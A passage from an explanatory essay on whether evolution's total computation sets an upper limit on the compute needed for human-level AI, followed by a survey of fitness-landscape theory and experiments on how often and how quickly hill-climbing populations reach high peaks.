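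Counting the animals that evolution tested misses this advantage. An engineer could run just as many trials with a worse encoding and get nowhere.

A complete re-run of evolution would build the encoding again, but Cotra's count may not cover that work because it starts with the first nervous systems, about 600 million years ago. By then the organisation of genomes had been evolving for some three billion years, and if ancient populations were anything like today's, microbes outnumbered the worms in her count by about five billion to one. Legg suggested that this earlier history may not matter, which is plausible for the chemistry of cells but less so if those years also produced an encoding in which one useful brain lies close to another. In that case, engineers would have to supply an equally good encoding themselves or run a search that the 10^41 FLOP doesn't include.

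Jennifer Lin turned this into an objection to Cotra's report in *a review of the bio anchors report* (April 2022). Engineers searching for an intelligent system have to choose which designs to consider. For neural networks, that means choosing a space of architectures, which specify a network's parts and how information flows between them. Lin argues that nobody knows how to specify a space that both contains an architecture capable of general intelligence and can be searched efficiently by a program. If she is right, evolution's total computation may not be an upper limit.

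The space of all computer programs presumably contains a general intelligence but is far too large to search, while a space small enough to search may not contain one. Suppose that each candidate gets 10^20 FLOP, which is a little over a day of a human brain's activity on Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP per second. A total of 10^41 FLOP is then enough to test 10^21 candidates. If failures provide no information about where to look next, that is roughly enough to exhaust a space of designs that differ in 70 yes-or-no choices. Every ten extra choices multiply the computation needed by about a thousand. Evolution succeeded in a vastly larger space because it could build on variants that already worked, an advantage that an engineer who copies only the number of trials won't have.

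Experience with automated design gives Lin some support. Researchers have written many programs that search for better architectures, but people invented the transformer, the architecture that made modern language models possible. Thomas, Parnichkun and colleagues (2025) think current methods for improving architectures fall short largely because of limited progress in designing search spaces, and they propose a new one. But these searches used a tiny fraction of the compute that evolution did, so their failures are weak evidence about what 10^41 FLOP could do.

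A reader who disagreed with Lin thought the dispute rested on intuitions about how likely the brain is to have a special architecture too complex for people imitating evolution to find. They might leave it out of their search space, or make the space so big that they couldn't find it even with 10^44 FLOP. The reader took Lin to put the chance of this at about 50% and Cotra at about 10%, and considered 5% generous given the history of AI and what we know about brains.

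A better argument for Cotra's side than intuition is that engineers need only an architecture that works, not necessarily the brain's. If many architectures work, even a crudely defined space may contain several. Lin's objection is strongest if workable architectures are rare, and nobody could have known in 2022 whether they were. Until someone specifies a suitable space, the upper limit rests on an unproven assumption that one can be found.

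### The limit may be true and useless

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, agrees that evolution was a wasteful designer, and therefore concludes that the resources it used are no guide to what any other designer would need. He argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021), a series of imagined conversations with forecasters. In one conversation, set in about 2006, a forecaster estimates that all brains before modern humans performed a total of roughly 10^43 operations. Yudkowsky replies that this is "just not a relevant fact."

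Yudkowsky's reason is that different designers use resources differently. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive as soon as computers can draw 20 watts. We know enough about digestion and transistors to see that the comparison is silly. He thinks comparing computation is just as silly, and that we fail to notice because we don't know how brains use computation or how the first AGI will. Inventing and training architectures is very unlike animals breeding and dying.

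The computation engineers need also depends on what they know. Yudkowsky suggests that with the knowledge of 1960 and an unlimited computer, the quickest way to AGI might have been a huge evolutionary tournament between programs, using 10^43 operations. By 2021 engineers had gradient descent, a training method that calculates which way to adjust each number in a network to reduce its errors. He credits it with reducing the requirement by ten orders of magnitude, towards the computation needed to run a single brain. He expected the requirement to keep falling because knowledge is rarely lost. He says that in 2006, without foreseeing gradient descent, he could tell that 10^43 was far too high.

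A supporter of the upper limit can answer that upper limits are supposed to be too high. Yudkowsky raises this point himself, but his reply is weak. He says the architecture behind the estimate might not work at all, and he suspects that a GPT-type language model scaled up to human size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. That is a reason to distrust estimates based on training large networks, but it doesn't affect a limit based on re-running evolution. His remark about 1960 comes close to accepting that limit. He also admits some justice in the complaint that an estimate that is predictably too high must hold as an upper limit. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that most of those who challenged the assumptions behind Cotra's main forecast turned out to be wrong about them, although her dates were too late, as Yudkowsky had said.

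An upper limit can be correct but unhelpful. In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. The scientist extrapolates the growth of ocean liners, using numbers Alexander admits to fudging, and predicts spaceships in 2052. When challenged, the scientist replies that you could always stand such a ship on its end and climb it into space. That would be an upper limit of a sort, but it wouldn't help anyone predict when rockets would arrive.

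Karnofsky replied that he found it hard to see how evolution's total computation could be irrelevant, since people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. Alexander quotes him as saying he would even take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power and showed insect-like abilities at around an insect's power consumption, and if no better measure were available. Karnofsky thinks computation is a better measure.

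The comments under Karnofsky's reply contain the clearest exchange on whether the limit is useful. One reader asked what would change if the estimate for evolution had been 10^60 operations instead of 10^43, and thought nothing would. Programmers often find ways to reduce the computation a method needs by a factor of ten. When they reduce it by a factor of ten billion, they have usually switched to a different method, and the amount of computation the old method needed is then no guide to how much the new one needs.

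Another reader answered with arithmetic. Suppose we know only that 10^23 operations are too few and 10^43 are enough. We could reasonably start by spreading our belief evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude in between. Each order of magnitude then gets a 5% probability, and the median estimate is 10^33. If the upper limit were 10^63, each would get only 2.5%. A project increasing its computation from 10^23 to 10^27 operations would have a 20% chance of success with an upper limit of 10^43 and a 10% chance with 10^63.

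The sceptic rejected the even spread because brute-force evolution is hopeless with little computation, and neural networks might stop improving at a point unrelated to how much computation evolution used. The sceptic is right about this, and anyone with good evidence about neural networks should rely mainly on that evidence. But a person who thought AI might well need 10^80 operations would learn a lot from a sound limit of 10^43.

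The limit would be more useful if engineers could reliably turn extra computation into progress. Carl Shulman argued in reply to Yudkowsky that hardware has driven more of AI's progress than human research effort has, partly because researchers with more computation can run more experiments. Kosoy noted that such a model could justify using biological totals of computation as upper limits. If researchers soon find the best method for whatever computation they have, they will match evolution's results by the time they have as much computation as it used, and sooner if its method was poor. But Kosoy doubted that one smooth relation between computation and performance would hold across very different methods.

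Computer chess supports this to some extent. The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, while modern hardware would have made the computation well over 1,000 times cheaper. But no practical amount of hardware would have made the old programs play as well as those of 2015. Extra computation helps only with a method that can use it, and supporters of the upper limit are relying on simulated evolution to be that method.

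Each of these objections depends on different facts. The objection from luck depends on how often a search like evolution's would reach human-level intelligence if it started again. For Baum and Lin, the issue is how much evolution owed to the way genomes encode bodies and brains, and whether engineers can write down an encoding that works as well. Yudkowsky's objection depends on how much less computation AI requires than evolution used. If the gap is many orders of magnitude, the limit can be correct and still be almost useless to engineers estimating how much computation they will need.

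## Do rugged landscapes trap hill-climbing populations?

How often a search like evolution's would succeed again depends partly on how often populations get stuck on low peaks. Real landscapes may well have a great many peaks, as Wright thought, but that doesn't mean populations tend to stop on low ones. Theorists have built landscapes with astronomical numbers of peaks that still have uphill paths running across them, and others with far fewer peaks and almost no such paths. Experimenters have also measured real landscapes, all for small pieces of molecules. Simulated populations do well on some of these and badly on others.

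### Three model landscapes

In the House-of-Cards model, the fitness of every genotype is an independent random number:

F(g) = η(g).

A parent's fitness gives no hint of its offspring's, which makes this the most rugged of the standard models. Its peaks are easy to count. With two alleles at each of L loci, a genotype has L neighbours. It is a peak if it is the fittest of a group of L + 1, namely itself and those neighbours, and each member of the group is equally likely to be the fittest. The chance is therefore 1/(L + 1). Since there are 2^L genotypes, the expected number of peaks is

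2^L/(L + 1).

Ten loci give 1,024/11, or about 93 peaks, and twenty give 1,048,576/21, or about 49,932. With a alleles per locus, each genotype has (a − 1)L neighbours, and the formula becomes a^L/((a − 1)L + 1).

*Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (Pahujani and Krug, 2025) uses this result to settle the disagreement between Wright and Fisher. Fisher was right that a given genotype is less likely to be a peak when there are more dimensions, since the chance falls from 9.1% at ten loci to 4.8% at twenty. But the total number of peaks still grows very rapidly, as Wright argued.

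The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model lets the theorist choose how many genes interact. There are N loci (the L of the other formulas), and each contributes an amount that depends on its own allele and on the alleles at K other loci:

F(g) = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)/N.

Each f is a table of random numbers, with one entry for every combination of the K + 1 alleles it depends on. If K is 0, the loci act independently and there is one peak. If K is N − 1, every mutation changes every contribution, and the model becomes the House of Cards.

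The Rough Mount Fuji model adds noise to a smooth cone:

F(g) = −c × d(g, g*) + η(g).

Here g* is a reference genotype, d is the number of loci at which g differs from g*, and c is the steepness of the slope. If c is zero, the model is again the House of Cards. When the slope is steep compared with the noise, the landscape has only one peak.

### Why several peaks need reciprocal sign epistasis

A landscape can't have two peaks without reciprocal sign epistasis. Of all the routes between two peaks, take the one with the highest low point, and let v be its least fit genotype. The genotypes just before and after v, u and w, are both fitter than v, and each differs from it by one mutation. Making both mutations in v produces a fourth genotype, z. If z were fitter than v, going from u to w through z would give a route with a higher low point, so z must be less fit than v. Then u and w, at opposite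 corners of a square, are both fitter than the other two corners, v and z, which is reciprocal sign epistasis.

In the two-peak cube, the best route between the peaks Abc (13) and ABC (16) goes through AbC (12). The fourth corner of the square these three form, ABc (11), is lower than all of them, as it must be for the argument to hold.

Such a square need not separate two peaks, as the detour cube showed. Srivastava and colleagues describe how a landscape with enough loci can have a single peak even though almost any pair of loci, in any genetic background, shows reciprocal sign epistasis. The only known guarantee of multiple peaks is weak: a landscape has at least two if it has reciprocal sign epistasis and no other kind.

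### Many peaks and open paths

Local peaks are less of an obstacle than they seem because a population needs only one uphill path, and a large landscape has an enormous number of paths. The House-of-Cards model allows an exact calculation.

Let fitness be a rank between 0 and 1, and take two genotypes that differ at l loci and by β in rank. A direct path between them makes each of the l mutations once and passes through l − 1 intermediates. For fitness to rise at every step, all the intermediates must have ranks inside the gap, which has probability β^(l−1), and they must come in the right order, which has probability 1/(l − 1)!. There are l! direct paths, so the expected number of accessible ones is

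l! × β^(l−1)/(l − 1)! = l × β^(l−1).

With β at 0.9, this gives 3.9 accessible paths at a distance of ten loci but only 0.003 at a hundred, so direct paths over long distances are nearly always inaccessible.

Indirect paths are another matter. A population may gain a mutation and later lose it, or pass through an allele found in neither the first genotype nor the last. A longer path is less likely to rise all the way, but the number of longer paths grows so fast that it more than makes up for this. Pahujani and Krug give a formula in which the expected number of such paths either grows or shrinks exponentially with the number of loci, depending on β. For two random genotypes with four alleles per locus, the dividing line is where

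[(e^(3β) + 3e^(−β))/4]^(1/4) × [(e^(3β) − e^(−β))/4]^(3/4) = 1.

The first bracket covers the quarter of loci at which the two genotypes happen to agree, and the second covers the rest. The solution is β ≈ 0.472. In a large landscape, a path almost certainly exists if the gap in rank is wider than 0.472 and almost certainly doesn't if it is narrower.

Nearly all peaks in a large House-of-Cards landscape rank close to 1, because each is fitter than its hundreds or thousands of neighbours. A typical peak is therefore accessible from any genotype ranked at least 0.472 below the top, or the lowest 52.8% of genotypes. Oros and Krug (2026), in *Random fitness landscapes are highly navigable*, derive this figure for the average size of a peak's basin, the set of genotypes with an accessible path to it. With two alleles per locus, the same formula gives about 28%. These basins overlap almost completely,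 so a low-ranking genotype can reach nearly any peak.

### Few peaks and closed paths

Reducing the number of interactions removes peaks, but it can also close the long paths. A simple version of the NK model shows why. *Structure and Accessibility of Fitness Landscapes* (Schmiegelt, 2022) treats NK-type landscapes as combinations of House-of-Cards landscapes. Suppose the loci come in pairs, each pair is a House-of-Cards landscape of four genotypes, and fitness is the average over the pairs. Each locus then interacts with just one other, so K is 1.

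One pair in three has two peaks and the rest have one, so a pair has 4/3 peaks on average. The peaks of the whole landscape are the combinations of the pairs' peaks, so their expected number is 4/3 raised to the number of pairs. This gives about 18 peaks for twenty loci, compared with 49,932 in the House of Cards, and about 1.8 million for a hundred loci, compared with 10^28.

Suppose a population starts on the lower peak of a two-peak pair. Mutations at other loci can't free it, because the pair's fitness doesn't depend on them. The third locus in the detour cube provided a way around only because it interacted with the other two. A given pair has two peaks with probability 1/3, and a random starting genotype is on the lower one with probability 1/4, so the pair is stuck with probability 1/12. A path to the highest peak exists only if no pair is stuck. The probability of that is 11/12 for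 two loci, 42% for twenty, 1.3% for a hundred and about 10^−19 for a thousand.

According to Srivastava and colleagues, NK landscapes in general behave like this when K stays fixed and the number of loci grows. Sparse interactions leave small groups of loci whose conflicts don't depend on the genetic background. These groups block every long-distance path, however much fitness differs between its ends.

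A population that can't reach the highest peak in the paired landscape loses only the difference in fitness between best and second best in each stuck pair. Its average fitness is as high with a thousand loci as with twenty. If intelligence requires every pair to be right, hill-climbing will almost never find it, but if it requires only most of them, the closed paths hardly matter.

Rough Mount Fuji landscapes also have fewer peaks than House of Cards landscapes, but here the change makes more paths accessible. With enough loci, any upward slope toward the reference genotype makes it accessible with high probability. Even a slight slope makes each mutation toward it more likely to increase fitness, and there are so many possible orders of mutation that at least one is very likely to increase fitness at every step.

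Another kind of structure allows more peaks than the House of Cards and still makes every peak easy to reach. A genotype can be described as a set of mutations added to an original type. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) studies landscapes where each peak is accessible from every subset and every superset of its own mutations. No peak can then be a subset of another, which limits the number of peaks to the number of ways of choosing half the loci. For ten loci the limit is 252, nearly three times the 93 expected in the House of Cards. Yet a population with none of the mutations can climb to any of the 252 peaks by adding that peak's mutations in any order.

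Srivastava and colleagues explain that landscapes have this property whenever a set of mutations always helps less, or harms more, as other mutations accumulate. This condition is a stricter form of diminishing returns, which researchers often find in evolution experiments.

### Five mutations and fifteen

Experiments can test which of these models real molecules resemble. Weinreich and colleagues began the modern measurements in 2006 with a gene for β-lactamase, an enzyme that lets bacteria break down penicillin and related drugs. Five mutations in this gene together raise resistance about 100,000-fold, as Krug (2019) recounts in *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes*. Weinreich's group made all 32 combinations of the mutations and measured the resistance each conferred. Resistance rose at every step in only 18 of the 5! = 120 orders in which the five mutations could arrive.

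Most of the 120 possible orders are closed, but the 18 open paths are plenty for the bacterium, so the result can be read as either bad or good news for evolution. An additive landscape would have allowed all 120 orders, while the formula for direct paths on a House-of-Cards landscape gives an expected number of at most five open paths. The real enzyme's landscape lies between the two, and later studies of similar size mostly found the same.

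A study of the virus that causes COVID-19 had a more extreme result. Fifteen mutations separate the receptor-binding part of the original strain's spike protein from that of the Omicron BA.1 variant, and they can occur in 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, orders. None of these orders strengthens the protein's binding to human cells at every step, yet Omicron evolved. Pahujani and Krug report the experimenters' explanation that the variant spread because it evaded human immunity, so binding strength was the wrong measure of fitness. A path can therefore look closed on a landscape measured in the laboratory even though a population has already taken it.

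### An enzyme with 514 peaks

The best-known large experiment is by Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*. They edited the gene for dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that the bacterium *E. coli* needs to live and that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. They varied nine DNA letters, which encode three neighbouring amino acids, giving 4^9 = 262,144 possible versions. They grew the mutants together in six cultures with a low dose of the drug and sequenced the gene before and after to see which versions had become more common. This gave fitness estimates for 99.7% of the possible versions.

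About 93% of the versions did not work. Papkou and colleagues dropped the non-working versions that had no working neighbour and analysed a connected network of 135,178 genotypes. The network had 514 peaks, 408 of them less fit than the natural enzyme. Seventy-four peaks, or 14%, counted as high, with resistance at least a hundred times the natural level.

They then simulated a million climbs from random starting points, and 76.5% ended on a high peak, after an average of between five and six mutations. In more detailed simulations that allowed competing mutants to coexist, 73.1% of populations reached a high peak, usually within 10,000 generations. The median basin of a high peak contained 69% of the network, compared with 28 genotypes for a low peak.

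A single position in the protein explains much of this. All 74 high peaks have aspartate or glutamate, two similar amino acids, at position 27, and 78% of the climbs to them began by acquiring one of them. A change that helps so much, almost regardless of what else is present, gives the landscape an overall slope, much as in the Rough Mount Fuji model. Still, only 21% of the shortest paths to a high peak are accessible from five mutations away, and only 1% from nine. But nine mutations can occur in 362,880 orders, so 1% still leaves more than 3,600 accessible paths.

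Papkou and colleagues started 1,000 climbers from each of 1,000 genotypes. For 209 of those genotypes, none of the climbers reached a high peak, and these account for nearly all the failures. On this landscape, a population that had a path to a high peak usually reached one.

### Regulatory sites

Results for the DNA that switches genes on and off are less encouraging. TetR is a bacterial protein that binds to a short stretch of DNA and turns off the resistance genes next to it. In *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024) varied eight letters of one binding site, which allows 65,536 versions. They put the gene for a fluorescent protein under the site's control, so cells glowed less when TetR bound more strongly, and then sorted the cells by brightness.

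The landscape they analysed had 17,765 genotypes and 2,092 peaks. That was only 23% fewer peaks than the average when they randomly shuffled the measurements among the genotypes. Just 58 peaks repressed the gene more strongly than the natural site. Only about 20% of simulated populations reached one of these, but that is seven times the share expected if every peak were equally likely.

The figure may be too low. The experiment yielded good data for only 27% of the possible versions, and on average for only a third of a genotype's neighbours. A genotype can look like a peak because data for its fitter neighbours are missing, and a path can look closed because data for one genotype along it are missing. Huang, Zhou and Li (2025), in *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*, tested the effect of gaps on simulated NK landscapes. Deleting half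 the genotypes cut their measure of access to the highest peak from 0.67 to 0.32. Westmann and colleagues also stress that they measured repression, not fitness. Strong repression saves a cell the resources needed to make resistance proteins, but it is a disadvantage when the antibiotic is always present.

*The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* reports much the same pattern for three other proteins. Only a minority of climbs reached the high peaks, but that was almost three times as many as on shuffled versions of the same landscapes.

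### Reachable is not the same as reached

Papkou and colleagues attributed their climbers' success to higher peaks having larger basins. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, asked whether this holds in other landscapes and whether it is enough to lead climbers to high peaks. They simulated a million climbs on each of six measured landscapes and counted how many ended among the highest 14% of peaks.

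| Landscape | Variable sites | Genotypes measured | Peaks | Average peaks after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR enzyme, *E. coli* | 9, with 4 states each | 261,382 | 4,055 | 9,342 |
| Ribosome-binding sequence, *E. coli* | 9, with 4 states each | 197,890 | 2,388 | 8,932 |
| Transfer RNA, yeast | 10, with 2 or 3 states each | 4,176 | 85 | 313 |
| Omicron spike protein | 15, with 2 states each | 32,739 | 135 | 2,042 |
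| Fluorescent protein, sea anemone | 13, with 2 states each | 8,192 | 75 | 589 |
| Antibody-binding protein, *Streptococcus* | 4, with 20 states each | 149,362 | 182 | 2,012 |

The share of climbs that reached the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. It was 69.1% for DHFR with all the measured genotypes included, and about 25% on House-of-Cards landscapes. Higher peaks had larger basins in all six cases, but the fluorescent protein's landscape, where this correlation was strongest, had the lowest success rate.

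Li and Zhang also found a mistake in the claim that made the DHFR result so surprising, that the network has about as many peaks as a maximally rugged landscape. Papkou and colleagues had calculated the expected number of peaks using only the working genotypes, but with the chance that a random genotype is a peak. A working genotype surrounded by broken ones is much more likely to be a peak. When Li and Zhang shuffled fitness among the working genotypes, they got 1,487 peaks on average, nearly three times the 514 observed. Climbers also succeeded at least as often on Rough Mount Fuji landscapes of similar size and with a similar fraction of peaks as they did on the DHFR landscape. So the DHFR landscape is easier to climb than a random one, but no easier than its ruggedness would suggest.

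In simulated landscapes of a fixed size, Li and Zhang found that ruggedness affected climbers' success far more than the correlation between height and basin size did. As they increased the noise in Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, the success rate fell from 96.3% to 26.4%. In NK landscapes with nine loci, it fell from 100% to 24.8% as K rose from 0 to 8. This need not contradict the theorists' result that sparse NK landscapes are less accessible than the House of Cards. Li and Zhang asked where climbers end up on a small landscape, while the theorists asked whether any path connects two distant genotypes on a very large one. Ruggedness also doesn't reliably predict which of two different kinds of real landscape will be harder to climb. The fluorescent protein has a smaller fraction of peaks than DHFR, yet climbers do much worse on it.

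In the House-of-Cards model, basins can be huge and climbers still do badly. A climber that picks at random among its fitter neighbours moves, on average, halfway from its current rank to the top with each step. With 27 neighbours per genotype, it runs out of fitter ones after four or five steps. The basins are so wide because they include long paths that gain very little rank at each step, and a climber that takes the first improvement it finds will almost never follow one. Such a climber is in the basin of nearly every peak but stops at the first one it reaches. Srivastava and colleagues cite Oros and Krug, along with Li and Zhang, for the conclusion that larger basins for higher peaks don't ensure that climbers will reach them.

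Other models and data support this. *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs* models bacteria whose resistance mutations slow their growth when no drug is present. At drug doses where some mutants outgrow the original type, that type has an accessible path to every peak. But at intermediate doses, where there are many peaks, populations often miss the fittest one. *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein* describes 10,000 climbs from the bottom of a measured RNA landscape. None reached the maximum within ten steps, and only 6% came within 5% of it. Their median fitness was still 92% of the maximum, so whether the climbs failed depends on how fit the molecule needs to be.

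For this reason Srivastava and colleagues propose a measure based on where populations finish, which they call navigational ruggedness:

R = 1 − Σ P(peak) × F(peak)/F(highest peak).

P is the probability that a population ends on a given peak, and the sum runs over all the peaks. In the two-peak cube, half the climbers from abc stop at 13 and half reach 16, so R is 1 − (0.5 × 13/16 + 0.5 × 1), or about 0.09. R still averages over outcomes, so a landscape would count as easy if nearly every population reached 90% of the maximum, even if intelligence needed 95%.

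### From nine DNA letters to an organism

Huang and colleagues searched the literature for landscapes in which experimenters had measured every combination of a set of mutations. They collected 155, covering 2.2 million variants, all for DNA, RNA or proteins. Nobody has measured a comparable landscape for a nervous system. The DHFR experiment varied nine DNA letters, whereas a human genome has about three billion.

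Making a landscape larger can change the results in either direction. Li and Zhang point out that peaks that are inaccessible in small landscapes often become accessible in very large ones, where the main delay may be finding a fitter genotype among many equally fit ones. But in sparse NK landscapes, adding loci makes paths inaccessible. Srivastava and colleagues describe Rough Mount Fuji simulations in which extra alleles created more accessible paths to the highest peak but made a population less likely to reach it.

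The choice of molecule matters too. Papkou and colleagues picked their three amino acids partly because resistance mutations often occur there. They expect that a less essential gene would have had more working variants and perhaps more paths, and that positions that interact more tightly, such as those directly involved in an enzyme's chemistry, might have had fewer. Random measurement errors create false peaks, making a landscape look harder to climb than it is. All these experiments start with a molecule that already has a function and test how well selection can improve it. Brains needed new cell types and new connections between them, and no one has mapped a landscape for those.

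The measured success rates matter little to the upper-limit argument if evolution has to reach only one high peak, since a 20% chance per attempt raises the expected computation only fivefold. They could matter much more for a brain, which depends on many genes and regulatory sites. Suppose that a hundred of these each had to reach a high peak, independently and without a second try, and that each had DHFR's 76.5% chance. The chance that all would succeed is about 2 in a trillion, which would raise the expected computation by nearly twelve orders of magnitude.

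That calculation is almost certainly too pessimistic. An animal with a second-best enzyme can still evolve a larger brain, changing environments turn peaks into slopes, and populations can leave a peak in ways that simple hill-climbing models leave out. If many different changes each tend to make a nervous system a little more useful, whatever else is present, the landscape has the overall slope of the Rough Mount Fuji model, and local peaks hinder evolution only slightly. The pessimistic figure matters only if complex cognition depended on many parts that would not have worked in second-best form, and no experiment so far has provided evidence about how many such parts there were.

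## How long a climb can take when nothing blocks it

A population that never gets stuck can still take a very long time to reach a peak. On a smooth landscape, one without sign epistasis, a climb over L two-state loci takes at most L steps. But theorists have built single-peaked landscapes on which a population would keep climbing for longer than the age of the universe. If the landscape for intelligence were like that, a copy of evolution's search could run out of time without ever encountering a fitness valley.

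### Improving every locus at once

Even L steps can overstate the time needed on a smooth landscape, because a population can improve many loci at once. Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, used this to answer the objection that random mutation would have taken impossibly long to produce complex species. In the objection, evolution works like a game in which a player has to find a word of L letters from an alphabet of K letters. The player guesses the whole word afresh in every round, which takes K^L rounds on average. Wilf and Ewens change one rule, so that the player keeps each correct letter and guesses again only at the others.

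After r rounds, the chance that a given letter is still wrong is (1 − 1/K)^r, so about L × (1 − 1/K)^r wrong letters remain. That number falls to one when

r = log L / log[K/(K − 1)],

which is close to K log L when K is large.

Wilf and Ewens use the example of a word with 20,000 letters, which stand for genes, and an alphabet of 40. The 40 comes from a rough estimate of how often helpful mutations arise. A newborn human carries 100 to 200 new mutations, of which about five fall in genes or in the DNA that regulates them. A million births a year therefore supply five million such mutations, or 250 per gene. If one in 10,000 is helpful, each gene has a 1-in-40 chance of a helpful mutation each year, so a round of guessing corresponds to a year. Dividing the natural logarithm of 20,000 (9.90) by that of 40/39 (0.0253) gives about 390 rounds. The last few letters take a little longer, so the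 full formula gives about 414. Guessing the whole word at once would take 40^20,000 rounds, or about 10^32,041. Wilf and Ewens print 10^34,040, apparently a slip, but this doesn't affect their point.

Four centuries is far too short a time to remake a genome. Wilf and Ewens acknowledge that chance eliminates many helpful mutations before they spread. A mutation with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of surviving, which raises K from 40 to 2,000 and the total to about 21,000 years. The time each mutation takes to spread adds to that, but these corrections still leave plenty of time.

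The result depends much more on the assumption that each letter is right or wrong independently of the others, so that selection can keep it as soon as it appears. If the genes had to improve in a fixed order, like the stages of Worden's sense organ, the waits would add up to 40 × 20,000 = 800,000 rounds. If no gene helped until all of them were right, the objectors' enormous number would be correct. Wilf and Ewens show that evolution has ample time if the landscape is smooth, but they don't show that real landscapes are smooth.

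### Climbs that double back

In *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019), Kaznatcheev distinguishes easy landscapes from hard ones. On easy landscapes, natural selection reaches a local peak in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of loci, L, such as L² or L³. On hard landscapes, the number of steps grows faster than any polynomial, as 2^L does. With 120 loci, L² is 14,400 and 2^L is about 10^36. Strictly, the labels apply to families of landscapes, since a single landscape has no rate of growth.

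A landscape can be hard even if it has only one peak. A landscape with sign epistasis but no reciprocal sign epistasis has a single peak, and a short uphill path leads there from every genotype. If we hold fixed the loci at which a population already matches the peak and let only the others vary, the remaining genotypes form a smaller landscape. This landscape also has a single peak, which must be the same one. A population that isn't there yet must therefore have a fitter neighbour within the smaller landscape, and moving to it corrects one locus. By always choosing such a step, a population would reach the peak in at most L steps, where L is the number of loci.

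Selection can't plan a route, though, and a population may take other uphill steps instead. Kaznatcheev (2020), in *Algorithmic Biology of Evolution and Ecology*, describes a landscape that misleads a population that always moves to its fittest neighbour. The loci come in pairs. With two pairs, the population starts at 00 00, the peak is at 00 11, and the steepest climb goes

00 00 → 11 00 → 11 11 → 00 11.

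Each arrow stands for two mutations, so the climb takes six steps. The population could have reached the peak in two steps by changing the second pair first. But mutations in the first pair bring larger immediate gains, so they spread first. The change in the second pair then makes those mutations harmful, and the population has to undo them.

With a third pair, the first two pairs go through their six steps, the third pair changes in two, and the first two pairs then go back in another six, making 14. Each extra pair doubles the length of the climb and adds two steps, so n pairs take 2^(n+1) − 2 steps. With 60 pairs, or 120 loci, the climb takes about 2.3 × 10^18 steps, even though the peak is only two mutations away at the start. Kaznatcheev supposes that a new mutation takes over the entire population every second, which is absurdly fast. Even at that rate, the climb would last about five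 times as long as the universe has existed.

A population that takes uphill steps at random might find the shortcut by chance, but in 2006 the mathematicians Jiří Matoušek and Tibor Szabó constructed single-peaked landscapes that are hard for random climbers too. Kaznatcheev explains that a climb from a random starting point on these landscapes almost certainly takes at least e^(c × L^(1/3)) steps, where c is a positive constant. This minimum grows far more slowly with L than the number of steps in the steepest climb. If c were 1, it would be about 140 steps for 120 loci and 6 × 10^11 steps for 20,000.

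### When every route is long

These single-peaked landscapes all have a short uphill path to the peak, even if selection tends not to follow it. But some landscapes with several peaks have starting genotypes from which every uphill path to any local peak is exponentially long. Kaznatcheev proved that this can happen in the NK model when each locus interacts with only two others.

A related result extends to populations that can also move downhill, change several loci at once or exchange genes through sex. Finding a local peak on these NK landscapes is as hard as any problem in PLS (polynomial local search), a class of problems in which a computer can quickly tell whether a solution has a better neighbour. If some evolutionary process always found a local peak quickly, and a computer could simulate it efficiently, the simulation would provide a fast method for every problem in the class. Most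 computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, investigate how sparse the interactions between genes must be to prevent very long climbs. The interactions form a network in which a line joins two loci if their effects depend on each other. If the network is a tree, with no loops, every climb over L loci takes at most L(L + 1)/2 steps. Networks with loops can have much longer climbs.

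Pathwidth measures how closely a network resembles a line. To find it, we slide a window along the network. Each locus enters the window once and leaves it once, and any two loci that interact must be in the window together at some point. The pathwidth is one less than the largest number of loci the window has to hold at once, using the order that keeps that number smallest. If each locus interacts only with the next one in a chain, the window has to hold only two loci and the pathwidth is one. If every locus interacts with every other, the window has to hold them all.

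Kaznatcheev and Volgering show that a pathwidth of three, or a window of four loci, is enough to make every climb from a chosen starting genotype exponentially long. Their landscape is a chain of units with eight loci each. Each unit pauses twice during its sequence of changes, and each time the next unit must go through its whole sequence before the earlier one can continue, so the number of runs doubles from one unit to the next. Six loci in each unit produce this doubling, and the other two hold the unit back until its turn. At every step only one mutation in the genome raises fitness, so the population can follow only one route. A chain of m units takes 10 × (2^m − 1) steps.

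| Landscape | How the population climbs | Steps with 120 loci | Steps with 480 loci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Any uphill steps | At most 120 | At most 480 |
| Tree-structured interactions | Any uphill steps | At most 7,260 | At most 115,440 |
| Paired loci that double back | Steepest steps | 2.3 × 10^18 | 3.5 × 10^72 |
| Eight-locus units, pathwidth three | Any uphill steps | 327,670 | 1.2 × 10^19 |

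Earlier landscapes of this kind had a pathwidth of at least four. Kaznatcheev and Volgering conjecture that three is close to the limit, and that networks only slightly more complicated than trees always have at least one reasonably short route to a peak.

### Worst cases and typical cases

All these hard landscapes are worst cases, because a mathematician arranged the fitness values to make the climb as long as possible. Kaznatcheev warns against concluding that they are common in nature, and Srivastava and colleagues say that the models grossly oversimplify evolution.

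Arithmetic gives another reason for doubt. Suppose the best genotype is a million times as fit as the starting one. If every step raises fitness by at least 1%, the climb can't have more than about 1,400 steps, because 1.01^1,400 is more than a million. The 120-locus climb has 2.3 × 10^18 steps, so the average gain in fitness would be about 6 × 10^−18 per step. Drift overwhelms selection once an advantage falls below roughly one divided by the population size, so a population would need more than 10^17 members to complete such a climb.

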